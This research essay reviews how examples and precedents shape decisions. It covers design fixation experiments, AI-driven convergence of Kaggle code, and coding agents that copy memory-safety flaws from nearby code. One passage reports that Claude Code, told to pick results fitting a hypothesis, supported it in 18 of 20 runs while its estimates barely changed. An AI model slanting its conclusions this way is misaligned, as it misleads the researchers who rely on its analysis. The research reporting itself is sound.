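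The gain depended on the vote. After marking the cases, participants also made a free decision, which did not have to match the applicable precedents. In the four groups where the vote had helped, free decisions were not detectably more accurate than decisions based on rules. Most of the Zurich doctors likewise did worse than a count of the diagnoses in front of them. In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed, and free decisions beat the rules by 20 points. Chen and Zhang could not test GPT-4 Turbo's free decisions because the 15 cases did not fit into its input together, so their results don't show how it would do in a task like Yao and colleagues'.

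The two studies are compatible. Chen and Zhang drew their precedents from the same decisions and ratings that defined the right answers, so the recorded outcomes were a good guide by design. They did not test a store with wrong outcomes. Under a binding vote, if two of three applicable cases had the wrong outcome, the decision would be wrong even if the model would have judged the new case correctly. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that relies on stored cases even more. Every stored case that is similar enough counts as one vote, and no language model checks the result. This avoids the problem that small changes in a policy's wording can alter a model's decision, but it makes the accuracy of the stored outcomes more important.

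Asking the model whether a past case applies gives some protection, because it directs attention to differences in the facts. A model that considered the question properly would set aside the case of the guests who left the hot tap running, whatever its recorded outcome. But Chen and Zhang's prompt showed the past decision next to the past comment, so the outcome could have influenced whether the model called the case relevant. A designer could hide the outcome until the model has judged relevance, then count it in the vote.

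## Whether examples narrow the range of designs people consider

Designers have to think of possible solutions themselves because a design brief doesn't list them, and an example can keep some from coming to mind. A refund request, by contrast, has only a few possible outcomes, so a misleading precedent can only change which one is chosen.

### Counting copied faults

David Jansson and Steven Smith first demonstrated design fixation in experiments published in 1991. They gave engineering students written design problems, such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable coffee cup that doesn't spill. A control group saw only the problem, and a fixation group also saw a picture of a solution. In the measuring-cup experiment, the control group had 15 students and the fixation group 16, according to 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), an anonymous outline of the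 paper on a Chinese mind-map site.

The pictured designs had deliberate faults. For example, the brief for the coffee cup ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the pictured cup had both. Jansson and Smith counted how many of each group's designs had a straw, had a mouthpiece or would leak. Some students will draw a straw without seeing the picture, so the measure of fixation is the difference between the groups. Deliberate faults make that difference easy to interpret, because a student may copy a good feature on its merits but has no reason to copy one that the brief forbids.

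Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but the fixation group's designs were closer to the picture. Crilly (2019) notes in *Creativity and fixation in the real world* that students repeated the faulty features even when instructed not to. Thirteen professional engineers at a Texas company also showed the effect.

Design fixation doesn't appear in everyone. A later conference paper, also called *Design fixation*, reports that replications found the effect in advanced engineering students but not in students of architecture and industrial design. *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, by Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, cites a possible reason from Purcell and Gero, who suggested that people fixate more on examples based on the principles of their own discipline. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 similar experiments, found that their methods and results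 varied widely.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short laboratory tasks. Crilly looked for cases in real projects and found few well-documented ones. In one, the British designer Kenneth Grange worked on a train whose locomotive and carriages would stay permanently coupled. The engineers' plans still included buffers, which a locomotive needs only for shunting separate carriages. They had always built locomotives and carriages separately, and the chief engineer admitted that nobody had thought to question the buffers until Grange did. The engineers had carried over a feature from past designs after the reason for it had gone, although no search program was involved.

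### When examples help

An experiment that only counts copied faults can show that examples do harm, but not that they help. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), which combined the results of 43 design studies, is the main reply to the claim that examples simply do harm. People who saw examples produced ideas that were closer to those examples and fell into fewer categories. But their ideas were also more novel, and the more they copied, the better their solutions tended to be.

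Sio and colleagues suggest that an example makes people search one part of the problem more deeply instead of moving between several. Suppose a student who has seen no example draws a bicycle rack for the roof, one for the boot and one for the towbar, each in its most obvious form. Another student sees an unusual rack that folds out of the bumper and draws three versions of it. The second student has covered one category instead of three, but their last version may be better and rarer than anything the first drew. Crilly's case studies describe a similar habit among successful professionals, who often develop one or a few concepts in detail.

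The correlation between copying and quality depends on the examples being good. In Jansson and Smith's tasks, students who copied more of the planted features produced worse designs.

Novelty and quality rose most when people saw fewer and less common examples, and a single uncommon one helped most. Ordinary retrieval tends to show people the opposite, since it returns several cases at once and its hubs are often typical ones. Designers could have the system return one unusual case instead. But if it returns the same unusual case to a thousand people, the ideas they develop from it will soon be common.

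How close an example is to the problem also seems to matter. Linsey and colleagues describe an experiment by Dahl and Moreau in which people who saw examples from the same field drew fewer analogies from distant fields. Solutions were more original when people saw no examples and the researchers encouraged them to use analogies. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, likewise argue that some examples restrict ideas while others stimulate them. This is a problem for retrieval because the closest match is the easiest to reuse and probably the most likely to keep a designer within familiar solutions.

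### Searched images and generated images

Designers can now ask an image generator for examples instead of searching for existing ones. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in a May 2023 experiment. Sixty people with some visual design experience had 20 minutes to sketch as many different characters as they could for a kind and intelligent chatbot. They all saw the same example, a friendly robot. Twenty worked without any other aid, 20 could use Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney V4, an image generator that is now long out of date.

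Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the study checked every sketch for 14 features of the robot. Two raters, who didn't know which group a sketch came from, also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types. Fluency is the number of sketches a person made. The other three measures are fractions:

fixation = features shared with the example / 14

variety = (types the person drew − 1) / (83 − 1)

originality = 1 − (other participants who drew the same type / 59)

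For example, someone whose sketches fall into four types gets a variety score of 3/82, or about 0.04. A sketch has an originality of 1 − 8/59, or about 0.86, if 8 of the other 59 participants drew one of the same type.

The published estimates come from statistical models, and the table converts them into ordinary units. The sketch figures assume that the model's counts exclude each person's first sketch, because the estimates add up to 277 only under that assumption.

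| Typical result | No aid | Google Images | Midjourney |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features shared with the example, out of 14 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Sketches per person | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Types of sketch per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Originality | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Both aids very probably made people stay closer to the robot. The difference between the aids is only a quarter of a feature, far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The drop in originality with Midjourney means that about two more of the other 59 people drew the same type of character, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call the effects on originality negligible.

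The Google group made the fewest sketches and covered the fewest types. The estimates therefore favour the generator over image search on both counts, although the difference may be due to chance. Two later papers report the opposite. *FocusGen* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that image generators lead to fewer and less varied ideas than traditional sources of inspiration, and *Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) says the same of the generator compared with image search.

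Much of the loss occurred because people weren't drawing while they looked for images. After an adjustment for drawing time, less than half of the Google group's drop in fluency remained, and the Midjourney group's drop disappeared. The Google group covered about as many types as one would expect from the number of sketches they made. In a project that lasts months, an hour spent looking at past designs would cause a much smaller loss.

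The fixation score can also overstate copying, because it counts ordinary features of the robot, such as arms and legs, that many characters have anyway. It also misses copying from images other than the robot. One participant typed "goddess" into Midjourney and then drew three similar women's faces, all close to the generated images. The drawings shared little with the robot, so they got low fixation scores. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement, because the person has moved from fixating on the first example to fixating on another.

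Participants' own requests explain part of the result. Of the 117 prompts they wrote, 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or a close variant of "chatbot", and 44% of the resulting images showed humanoid robots like the example. The more of the example's features an image had, the more the next sketch tended to have (a correlation of 0.56). Someone who already has a robot in mind will both ask for one and draw one, so the correlation doesn't prove that the images caused the copying. People who search a case base also choose their own queries, so the results may reflect a fixation they already had.

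The experiment varied access to a search engine but not the images the search returned, so it can't show whether a better selection would have helped. Every participant also had the robot example, so 3.3 features is not a baseline free of fixation.

Real and generated designs differ in ways that a 20-minute sketching task can't reveal. A retrieved design may come with a record of how it performed, such as whether the rack fell off the car, while a generated picture has no such record. But an image generator usually gives two people different pictures for the same prompt, while a search engine may give both the same results. The generated pictures vary less than they seem to. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, point out that separate sessions with language models draw on the same training and tend to produce similar ideas. They cite a 2024 experiment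 by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model's ideas improved individual work but reduced the variety across people.

Direct comparisons of AI-generated and real examples give mixed results. Lin and colleagues describe DesignAID, a tool that people found more inspiring than search-based tools, but whose generated ideas they rated as less valuable. UX Tigers, a usability site, cites an experiment in which people had 18% more ideas after seeing an AI-made image than after seeing a traditional photograph. The site attributes this to the oddness of the generated image, which it says prompted more associations. If so, the advantage may come from showing something uncommon, as Sio and colleagues' results would suggest, and an unusual real design might work just as well.

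### Contests with visible entries

Some design contests are open, meaning entrants can see one another's submissions while they work, and others are blind. De Freitas and colleagues summarise several studies of such contests and report that entries in open contests are better on average but much less original. Entrants learn what works from the leading entries and also copy how they look.

In field experiments for *The Impact of Visibility in Innovation Tournaments*, Wooten and Ulrich found that the quality of entries varied more when entrants couldn't see one another's work. They describe this variation as usually desirable, because a sponsor typically wants a few excellent entries and can ignore the rest.

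Whether openness helps therefore depends on how many people enter. Suppose entries to a blind contest score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and opening the contest raises the average to 53 but cuts the standard deviation to 8. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five entries will be about 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.51.

| Expected score of the best entry | Blind contest | Open contest |
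| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 entries | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| 100 entries | 75.1 | 73.1 |

With five entrants, the sponsor does slightly better with an open contest. With 100, it does worse, because the loss of variation outweighs the better average. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a firm that shows its designers past work. A firm that will build every design should care mostly about the average, while one that will pick a single design out of a hundred should be more reluctant to show everybody the same precedents.

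In a software contest in computational biology, some entrants could see other people's solutions during the contest, while the rest could see them only at the end. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* reports that late disclosure attracted more entrants and more effort, and led to a wider range of approaches. But entrants also spent much of that effort on approaches that weren't the best available, which earlier disclosure might have prevented.

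In another field experiment, 540 people entered six contests on Atizo, a European platform, for companies that wanted ideas for products such as pillows. Each entrant saw either 2 or 10 earlier ideas, which researchers picked at random from a small pool. The companies then rated the originality of every entry without knowing how many ideas the entrant had seen. On a seven-point scale, the average for each entrant's most original idea was 2.63 among those who saw 2 ideas and 2.38 among those who saw 10. Usefulness was no higher among those who saw 10 ideas (4.44, compared with 4.55 for those who saw 2). The earlier ideas came from five ordinary members and weren't leading entries, so entrants may have had little to learn from them.

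Fixation may not be the reason for the drop. In a follow-up, 400 people listed unusual uses for a brick after seeing 5 or 50 earlier ideas. The researchers told half the people that they were competing against those ideas and had to be different. In that group, the rating of people's best idea was 3.05 out of 5 among those who saw 5 ideas and 2.82 among those who saw 50. For the others, who thought of the ideas as examples, the rating hardly changed (3.06 and 3.10), and those who saw 50 came up with more ideas of their own. People in the competitive group felt less free to express themselves when they saw 50. Having to avoid the examples seems to have hurt their work, whereas a fixated designer stays too close to the examples.

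This limits what we can learn from contests about precedent retrieval. A firm's engineers are usually free to reuse the designs a search returns, so they should feel less of this pressure. Engineers who need to work around a rival's patents are more like the contestants.

Entrants may also conform on purpose. ESMT Berlin's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas*, a summary of research on outside contributors, suggests hiding which ideas a company has selected so that people don't just offer what they think it wants. If a case base holds only approved designs, a designer who copies them may be sensibly guessing what the reviewer will approve next.

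### Remedies

Designers don't reliably notice their own fixation. At a workshop in 2008, Linsey and colleagues asked people who teach and research engineering design to invent a device for shelling peanuts without electricity. One group saw only the problem, another also saw a poor example, and a third saw the same example along with materials such as analogies and a list of energy sources. The second group fixated on the example and was only partly aware of its influence. The extra materials reduced the effect, but the third group received them all together, so the experiment can't show which ones helped.

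Warnings have had mixed results. Jansson and Smith's students copied features they had been told not to use. Chrysikou and Weisberg later used the same examples and found that instructions could cancel the effect. According to Linsey and colleagues, those instructions explained the example's shortcomings, which may work better than only asking people not to copy. If so, a case base should record what went wrong with a design alongside the design. Teaching people about fixation may help too. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, found that it reduced copying among 12 student teams who worked on Jansson and Smith's problems (p = 0.025).

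Asking people for variety in general terms seems to do little to make their ideas more varied. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Deng, Brucks and Toubia that used a prompt to list short ideas and then revise them to be bolder and more different from one another. The prompt made a language model's ideas considerably more varied but had almost no effect on people's ideas.

Another option is to show examples with less detail. A finished-looking picture already specifies the shape, colour and material, so it leaves a designer little to work out. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which abstract or partly completed examples reduced fixation and made people's ideas more varied. Professional car designers told Lin and colleagues that generated images were "too complete" to build on.

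Lin and colleagues built a tool called Inkspire in response. It turns an abstract theme into concrete analogies, so a "protective car" might become a "tortoise car". It also reduces each generated image to a faint outline under the designer's own drawing. Users rated it higher for inspiration and exploration than a standard sketch-to-image tool, and produced many more concept sketches with it. These ratings are weak evidence that their designs became more varied, since even design teachers misjudge how much an example has influenced them. The tool also changed several things at once, so we can't credit its success to the outlines alone.

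Sketching before looking at examples is like recording a diagnosis before seeing similar scans. Few people in the Midjourney group did this on their own; only 10 of the 92 sketches came before the person's first prompt. Linsey and colleagues describe an experiment by Tseng and colleagues that gives some support for waiting to look at examples. Information from a distant field influenced people's solutions only if they had already started on the problem, while closely related information could influence them even if they saw it beforehand. This is a reason to show distant analogies after people have started, but it doesn't establish that an early sketch protects them from the influence of a close example.

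In the Atizo experiment on contests, showing fewer ideas or grouping similar ones together on the screen reduced the harm. Like diverse ranking of search results, grouping saves people from reading the same idea several times, but it leaves every idea available.

De Freitas and colleagues describe a remedy from Wu, Aridor and Timoshenko, who propose showing contestants AI-generated variants of the leading entries in place of the originals. Each variant keeps the composition or motif that makes an entry work but changes how it looks, so that designers can learn from it without all copying the same look. If different designers saw different variants, their copies would also be less alike. This could preserve more variety than showing everyone the originals, but a fault in the part that stays the same, such as a coffee cup lid that leaks because of how it closes, would appear in every variant.

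## Whether AI assistance is making code more alike

Code is a good place to look for homogenization on a large scale, because programmers took up AI assistants early and a computer can compare tens of thousands of programs. Design experiments rarely compare more than a few hundred drawings, since people have to judge whether two sketches show the same idea. Most of the studies of code compare programs from before and after the arrival of AI, or the output of different models, without varying which past code is retrieved.

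### Wording and approach

Two programs can be alike in wording (the names and commands the programmer typed) or in approach (the method that solves the problem). Suppose two programmers at the refund shop each write code to find late parcels. One compares every delivery date with the promised date, and the other trains a model to predict lateness from the postcode. If both load the courier's log with the same commands and call the result "late_parcels", their programs are similar in wording but different in approach.

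In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) measured how programs differ in both wording and approach. The wording measure counts the words and symbols in each program, along with adjacent pairs, and gives more weight to rarer ones, much as BM25 does in search. The approach measure compares embeddings from Voyage code-3, a model trained for code search, which depend less on the exact words. For both measures, distance is one minus the cosine similarity.

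As a check, Burtch built 25 versions of a machine-learning program by combining five methods with five sets of variable names, leaving the rest of the code unchanged. The average distances were:

| Pair of programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The two measures clearly respond to different things, at least in programs this tidy.

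An average distance can miss some kinds of narrowing. If half of the entries in a contest are nearly identical, and so are the other half, the average distance may still be large although there are only two solutions. Burtch therefore also calculated the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the entries vary:

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the total variance along direction *k*. If the variance is spread evenly over four directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

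### The Kaggle contests

The website Kaggle hosts machine-learning contests. Everyone in a contest works on the same task, and many entrants publish their code. Burtch analysed 61,565 public Python submissions to 285 contests from 2019 to mid-2026.

The clearest convergence is in the random seed, a number that makes a program's random steps come out the same way each time it runs. Programmers usually treat the value as arbitrary, and many pick 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 91.9% by May 2026.

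The share had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT. Burtch's text gives the later growth as 0.92 points a month, but in the regression table 0.92 is the increase in the monthly growth rate, which makes the new rate about 1.2 points. Only the higher rate would raise the share from 42% to 92% in three and a half years.

Burtch then masked the seeds and compared the rest of the code. The average distance in wording between entries to the same contest had been steady at about 0.78. After ChatGPT's release it began falling by 0.0017 a month, a total of about 0.07 by mid-2026. Wording also converged among people who had entered contests before ChatGPT existed, so newcomers who rely on AI don't explain the fall.

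The trend in approach did not change significantly. Measured by average distance, this is weak evidence that approaches stayed diverse. The estimated change was a decrease of 0.0007 a month, but the 95% confidence interval extended to a decrease of 0.0021, so a shift as large as the one in wording remains possible. Effective rank gives better evidence. For wording, effective rank started at about 33, and its trend fell by 0.160 a month. For approach, the confidence interval for the change in trend ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.106, which rules out a comparable fall. A different embedding model gave the same result.

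Burtch also examined parts of the wording separately and found that variable names, library names and the commands for loading, rearranging and plotting data became more alike, but the commands that call a machine-learning algorithm did not. Most of the convergence was among submissions that were already conventional, and the most unusual ones stayed about as unusual as before.

To explain this, Burtch distinguishes the choices people specify from those they delegate. An entrant might ask an assistant for a particular algorithm but say nothing about the random seed or how to load the data. The model then fills in the missing details, and tends to do so in the same way for everyone. This explanation fits the breakdown well, but it remains only plausible because Burtch had no record of what entrants asked for. Kaggle also rewards people who find something their rivals have missed, which gives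 entrants a reason to choose the algorithm themselves.

A change in trend after November 2022 doesn't prove that AI caused the change. For more direct evidence, Burtch trained a classifier to recognise comments written by a language model and used it to estimate the share of AI-assisted submissions in each contest. The classifier flagged about 1% of submissions at first and about 17% by mid-2026. The true share is probably higher, because people can delete or rewrite a model's comments.

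Contests with a 10-point higher AI share had 0.017 less distance in wording and 0.009 less distance in approach (p = 0.028). Burtch's summary that there is no evidence of convergence in approach is therefore a little too strong. But effective rank for approach showed no clear link with AI share, and the association with distance may not be causal. A task with a well-known standard solution could both attract AI-written entries and make everyone's approach similar.

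More similar code was also associated with shared failure. Kaggle ranks entrants on a public test during the contest and on a hidden one at the end. Across 129 contests, contests with more similar submissions tended to have larger drops in score from the public test to the hidden one. Most of the variation in similarity comes from differences between tasks, so this is weak evidence about AI's effect, but it is a reason to care about convergence even when each program looks fine by itself.

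The analysis leaves out the clearest cases of working from a precedent. Kaggle lets entrants copy, or "fork", someone else's published code with one click, and Burtch excluded forks along with near-duplicates. That is sensible in a study of AI, but the results cover only what remains after much of the direct copying has been removed. The share of forks had been rising before ChatGPT, and the trend later turned slightly downward, although the change could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Some entrants may now ask a model for code they used to copy from each other.

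### When people leave the design to the model

If the choices people leave to AI become more alike, their approaches to problems should too once they stop choosing those themselves. Burtch expects this to happen with routine work, such as when a developer wants a bug fixed and doesn't care how.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of which libraries, or packages of ready-made code, AI models choose to import. Eight models, all now old, were given 525 Python tasks with prompts that asked for an external library but didn't name one. Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries in total, while the reference solutions used 34. The count therefore doesn't show that the models were unusually narrow, though Twist and colleagues call it a lack of diversity.

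In the same study, NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. Each of the eight models wrote the first code for a database project 100 times, and each used the library SQLAlchemy at least 99 times. For projects that need high performance, where programmers generally prefer compiled languages such as C++ or Rust, the models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust. The models answered from training alone, so retrieval can't have caused these results.

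Newer models also reuse familiar designs. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build entire libraries from descriptions that listed the required functions but left the design open. In 11 of 15 tasks, the agents reproduced the main abstractions of an existing library written by people. For example, when asked for a Rust library that reads the options a user types after a command, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both copied the design of clap, the established library for that job.

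This convergence in approach came from the models' training, since the agents worked offline without a copy of the library they were imitating. It may look stronger than it is. Orlanski and colleagues derived their example problems from real uses of the existing libraries, which could have steered the agents towards the same design. They also didn't give the task to human programmers, many of whom would probably have thought of clap too.

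Changing the instructions reduced the convergence somewhat. In one version, Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that only other agents would use its library, and had it sketch sample programs before designing anything. The share of public names its libraries had in common with the existing ones fell from 19.4% to 13.4%. Agents that used the new libraries also wrote somewhat simpler programs, so the familiar design was not always the best one.

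The evidence from data analysis is more mixed. In an earlier project, 73 teams of social scientists used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their results varied widely. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same question to two agents, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each 20 times from scratch. They compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

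Each run or team produced a set of statistical models, and Alizadeh and colleagues recorded which of 174 possible choices each model used, such as which countries to include. The similarity of two models is the number of choices they share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 if their choices are exactly the same.

| Pair of statistical models | Median similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Both by Codex | 0.70 |
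| One by Claude Code, one by Codex | 0.55 |
| Both by human teams | about 0.45 |
| Both by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| One by a human team, one by Codex | 0.45 |
| One by a human team, one by Claude Code | 0.38 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents did not converge on a single strategy and were at least as varied as the human teams. The table is consistent with that for Claude Code, but Codex's models were much more alike than the human teams' were. The two agents, which come from different companies, also resembled each other more than two human teams typically did.

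Even Claude Code's result can be read another way. It fitted about 53 models per run, three times as many as Codex, because it systematically tried alternatives. If all 20 runs had tried the same 53 alternatives, the models would still differ from one another, but the runs would be identical. Homogenization is similarity between runs, which a comparison of individual models can't measure. There are some signs of it. The largest group of identical models contained 18 for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, but only 3 for the human teams. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same set of 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

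The results were broadly similar. Most estimates in all three groups were too close to zero to show an effect in either direction (58.5% for the human teams, 60.8% for Codex and 76.8% for Claude Code). Claude Code's estimates varied less than the human teams' on three of the seven outcomes. Few runs or teams concluded that the hypothesis was right: 2 of 20 for Claude Code, 3 of 20 for Codex, and 8 of 72 in the original project.

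Those conclusions shifted when Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to choose the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but 18 of its 20 runs now supported the hypothesis. The number of supporting runs for Codex rose only from 3 to 5. If everyone gives an agent the same slanted instruction, conclusions can therefore become uniform while methods stay varied.

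Like the human teams, the agents could search the web. The experiment didn't vary what the agents found, so it can't show whether published analyses made their work more alike.

### Code inside existing projects

Most programming takes place in projects that already have code, and an agent reads some of that code before writing more. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, by Twist and Zhang (2025), looked at 26,760 changes that coding agents proposed to 1,832 public projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than the few dozen in the earlier tests. Twist and Zhang suggest that the context of a real project leads agents to choose from a wider range of libraries.

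A simpler explanation is that the variety came mostly from the people who had set up the 1,832 projects. Only 1.3% of the changes in the study added a new library to a project's list of requirements, and in the rest the agents presumably used what the project already had. The study also doesn't compare these changes with ones people made to the same projects.

Still, this is the best hint so far of what retrieval might do. An agent that follows the surrounding code will use the library each project already uses, even if its training favoured another. Local precedents could therefore make each project more uniform while keeping projects different from each other.

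Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, measured uniformity within projects. They took 25 Java and 25 Python projects, all begun before 2021 and still active, and compared snapshots from 2021 (before ChatGPT), 2024 (when developers may have used language models) and 2026 (when the projects showed traces of coding agents). For 2021, they used all the functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) in the snapshot. For 2024 and 2026, they used only functions added since the previous snapshot.

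Marchezan and colleagues paired each function with its 20 nearest neighbours in the same project and scored the pairs on how similar they were in wording and approach. In Java, the paired functions became less similar in wording after 2021, and less similar in approach on one of two measures. In Python, no change was statistically significant. They conclude that the results challenge the assumption that AI necessarily homogenizes code.

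That conclusion is broader than the measurements support, because the study compared code only within each project. If all 50 projects had adopted the same function for reading dates, each would contain it once and no score would change. The paper's introduction defines similarity as arising across projects, but its limitations section acknowledges that the study doesn't measure convergence between them. The study's findings therefore don't contradict the Kaggle results, which compare different people's solutions to the same task.

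The fall in Java may also be partly an artefact of sample size. The 2021 snapshots had about 20,000 functions per project, while the later periods had only about 2,000 new ones each. A function's 20 nearest neighbours will usually be closer when there are ten times as many candidates, even if programmers write the same way. Marchezan and colleagues mention this possible bias, which pushes the results towards the fall they found.

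The two later periods are fairer to compare because they had almost equal numbers of functions. Between them, similarity in Java hardly changed. In Python, similarity in wording rose, though the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.063). On this evidence, coding agents have not clearly made the code within each project more uniform, but they haven't made it more varied either. All 50 projects had adopted agents, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without them.

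Two functions from the agent period, one in the main program and one among the tests, use nearly the same code to look up a workspace's identifier by its name. They show what copying a local precedent can look like. An agent may have found the first function and adapted it, or a person may have pasted it, but the project's history doesn't show which.

### Separating retrieval from generation

None of these studies separates the effect of retrieved code from that of a model's training. The experiment that comes closest is in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), where agents saw finished examples of the work they were doing. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for an American share fund and six hypotheses to test. Each agent first worked alone, then revised its report after written criticism from AI reviewers, and then revised it again after seeing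 the five highest-rated reports.

Working alone, the agents disagreed widely on some questions, often because of a single choice. For trading volume, the middle half of their estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Agents could defensibly count either dollars or shares, and that choice explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points.

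The written criticism barely reduced the disagreement, but the five example reports removed most of it. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation, as the agents adopted the choices in the top reports without new analysis to justify them. No group revised a second time without seeing the reports, but since the first revision had so little effect, a second revision alone is unlikely to explain the change. The lost disagreement was informative, because a reader could see from it how much the answer depended on a choice between dollars and shares.

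This is strong evidence that past work can make agents' output more alike, but the study differed from ordinary retrieval in two ways. Gao and Xiao chose the examples by rating, not by similarity. The reports also answered exactly the same questions with the same data, so agents could copy them without adapting them. A search for similar code usually returns a looser match, which an agent may follow less closely.

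A cleaner experiment would run one agent many times on the same programming task and randomly assign past code to each run. Some runs would include no past code, some would all include the same case, and the rest would each include a different case of similar quality. The researchers would then measure how similar the finished programs are in wording and approach, and whether they work.

An invented example shows why all three groups are necessary. Suppose that without a past case, the agent chooses the same design in 70% of runs and a different rare design in each of the rest. Suppose also that when it sees a past case, it copies that case's design 60% of the time and otherwise chooses as before.

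| What the runs see | Chance that two runs use the same design |
| --- | --- |
| No past case | 49% |
| The same case, with the agent's favourite design | 77% |
| The same case, with an unusual design | 44% |
| A different case each, all with unusual designs | 8% |

The agent copies equally often in the last three rows, but retrieval can make programs much more or much less alike, depending on whether everyone gets the same case and whether that case matches what the model would have written without it. Researchers who only switched retrieval on and off could find either effect without learning its cause.

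The researchers should also pick the cases themselves rather than let the agent search for them. When Orlanski and colleagues watched GPT-5.6 Luna work with an existing library, it searched the files for names it predicted would be there and left other useful functions unused. If agents generally search this way, what they retrieve already reflects their training, and comparing agents that search with agents that don't would mix up the two causes again.

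## How flaws in existing code enter new code

OpenSC, open-source software for smart cards, includes a function that builds a file's path by adding a two-byte identifier to the parent folder's path. The space for a path is limited, so the function should first check that the extra bytes will fit. Without this bounds check, the program may write past the end of that space into other memory.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed that part of the function and asked a coding agent to write it again. The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, searched the project and read a file that does nearly the same job for another type of card. It included a bounds check in the new code when that file had one and omitted it when the file did not. Both versions of the file work in everyday use, so an ordinary test run would not have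 revealed the missing check.

This is close to the experiment missing from the studies of code similarity, because the task stays the same and the researchers choose the existing code. But they measured whether the new code was secure, not how similar the programs were.

### The same task next to secure and insecure code

Sun and colleagues built 20 such tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. For each task, they removed code where the project once had a known memory error and briefly described what the missing code should do. Each task had one version in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and another in which that code had a similar error. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and didn't crash on an input known to trigger the old error.

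Five models (Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3) each made 100 attempts at each version. On average, their success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. Sol had the largest gap, 49 points, with a success rate of 91.0% when the similar code was secure and 42.0% when it was insecure. The smallest gap was 25 points.

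Most coding tasks would probably show a smaller gap, because every task in the study gave the agent something to copy. Of the 1,507 known errors the researchers started from, 253 had a fix inside a single function and similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept 20. The tasks also have no neutral version, because an agent can't complete part of a real project without reading the rest. The gap therefore combines the harm from insecure code with the benefit from secure code.

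Another experiment separates the two. Agents wrote the server side of 24 small web applications in each of four programming frameworks, 96 tasks in all. Each project contained either no other applications or up to five finished neighbours, which the new application didn't need. The researchers had made a secure and an insecure version of each neighbour. A new application succeeded only if it passed every functional and security test. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no neighbours. Opus 5's gain and Sol's loss are calculated from the published averages.

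| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 |

The losses are small. Each model made 288 attempts per condition, and with insecure neighbours GLM 5.3 had 13 fewer successes, Sol had 10 fewer and Opus 5 had 6 fewer. Any one of these drops could be due to chance. The average gap of 7.8 points between secure and insecure neighbours is better evidence, since all three models did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones.

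Agents seem to repeat the specific flaws of insecure neighbours rather than become careless in general. When the neighbours had a single kind of flaw, such as poorly protected passwords, the new code mainly had more flaws of that kind. When the neighbours had only flaws that couldn't occur in the new application, success rates changed little and in no consistent direction. In a version of the test where agents were told to follow the project's style, five neighbours had a larger effect than one, whether the effect was good or bad.

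Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was much larger in the C and C++ tasks because agents had to read the surrounding code to complete them. That is plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways, including how the existing code was chosen. The C and C++ code was chosen for its similarity to the missing part, while the neighbouring applications only had to share a possible kind of flaw.

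### What instructions change

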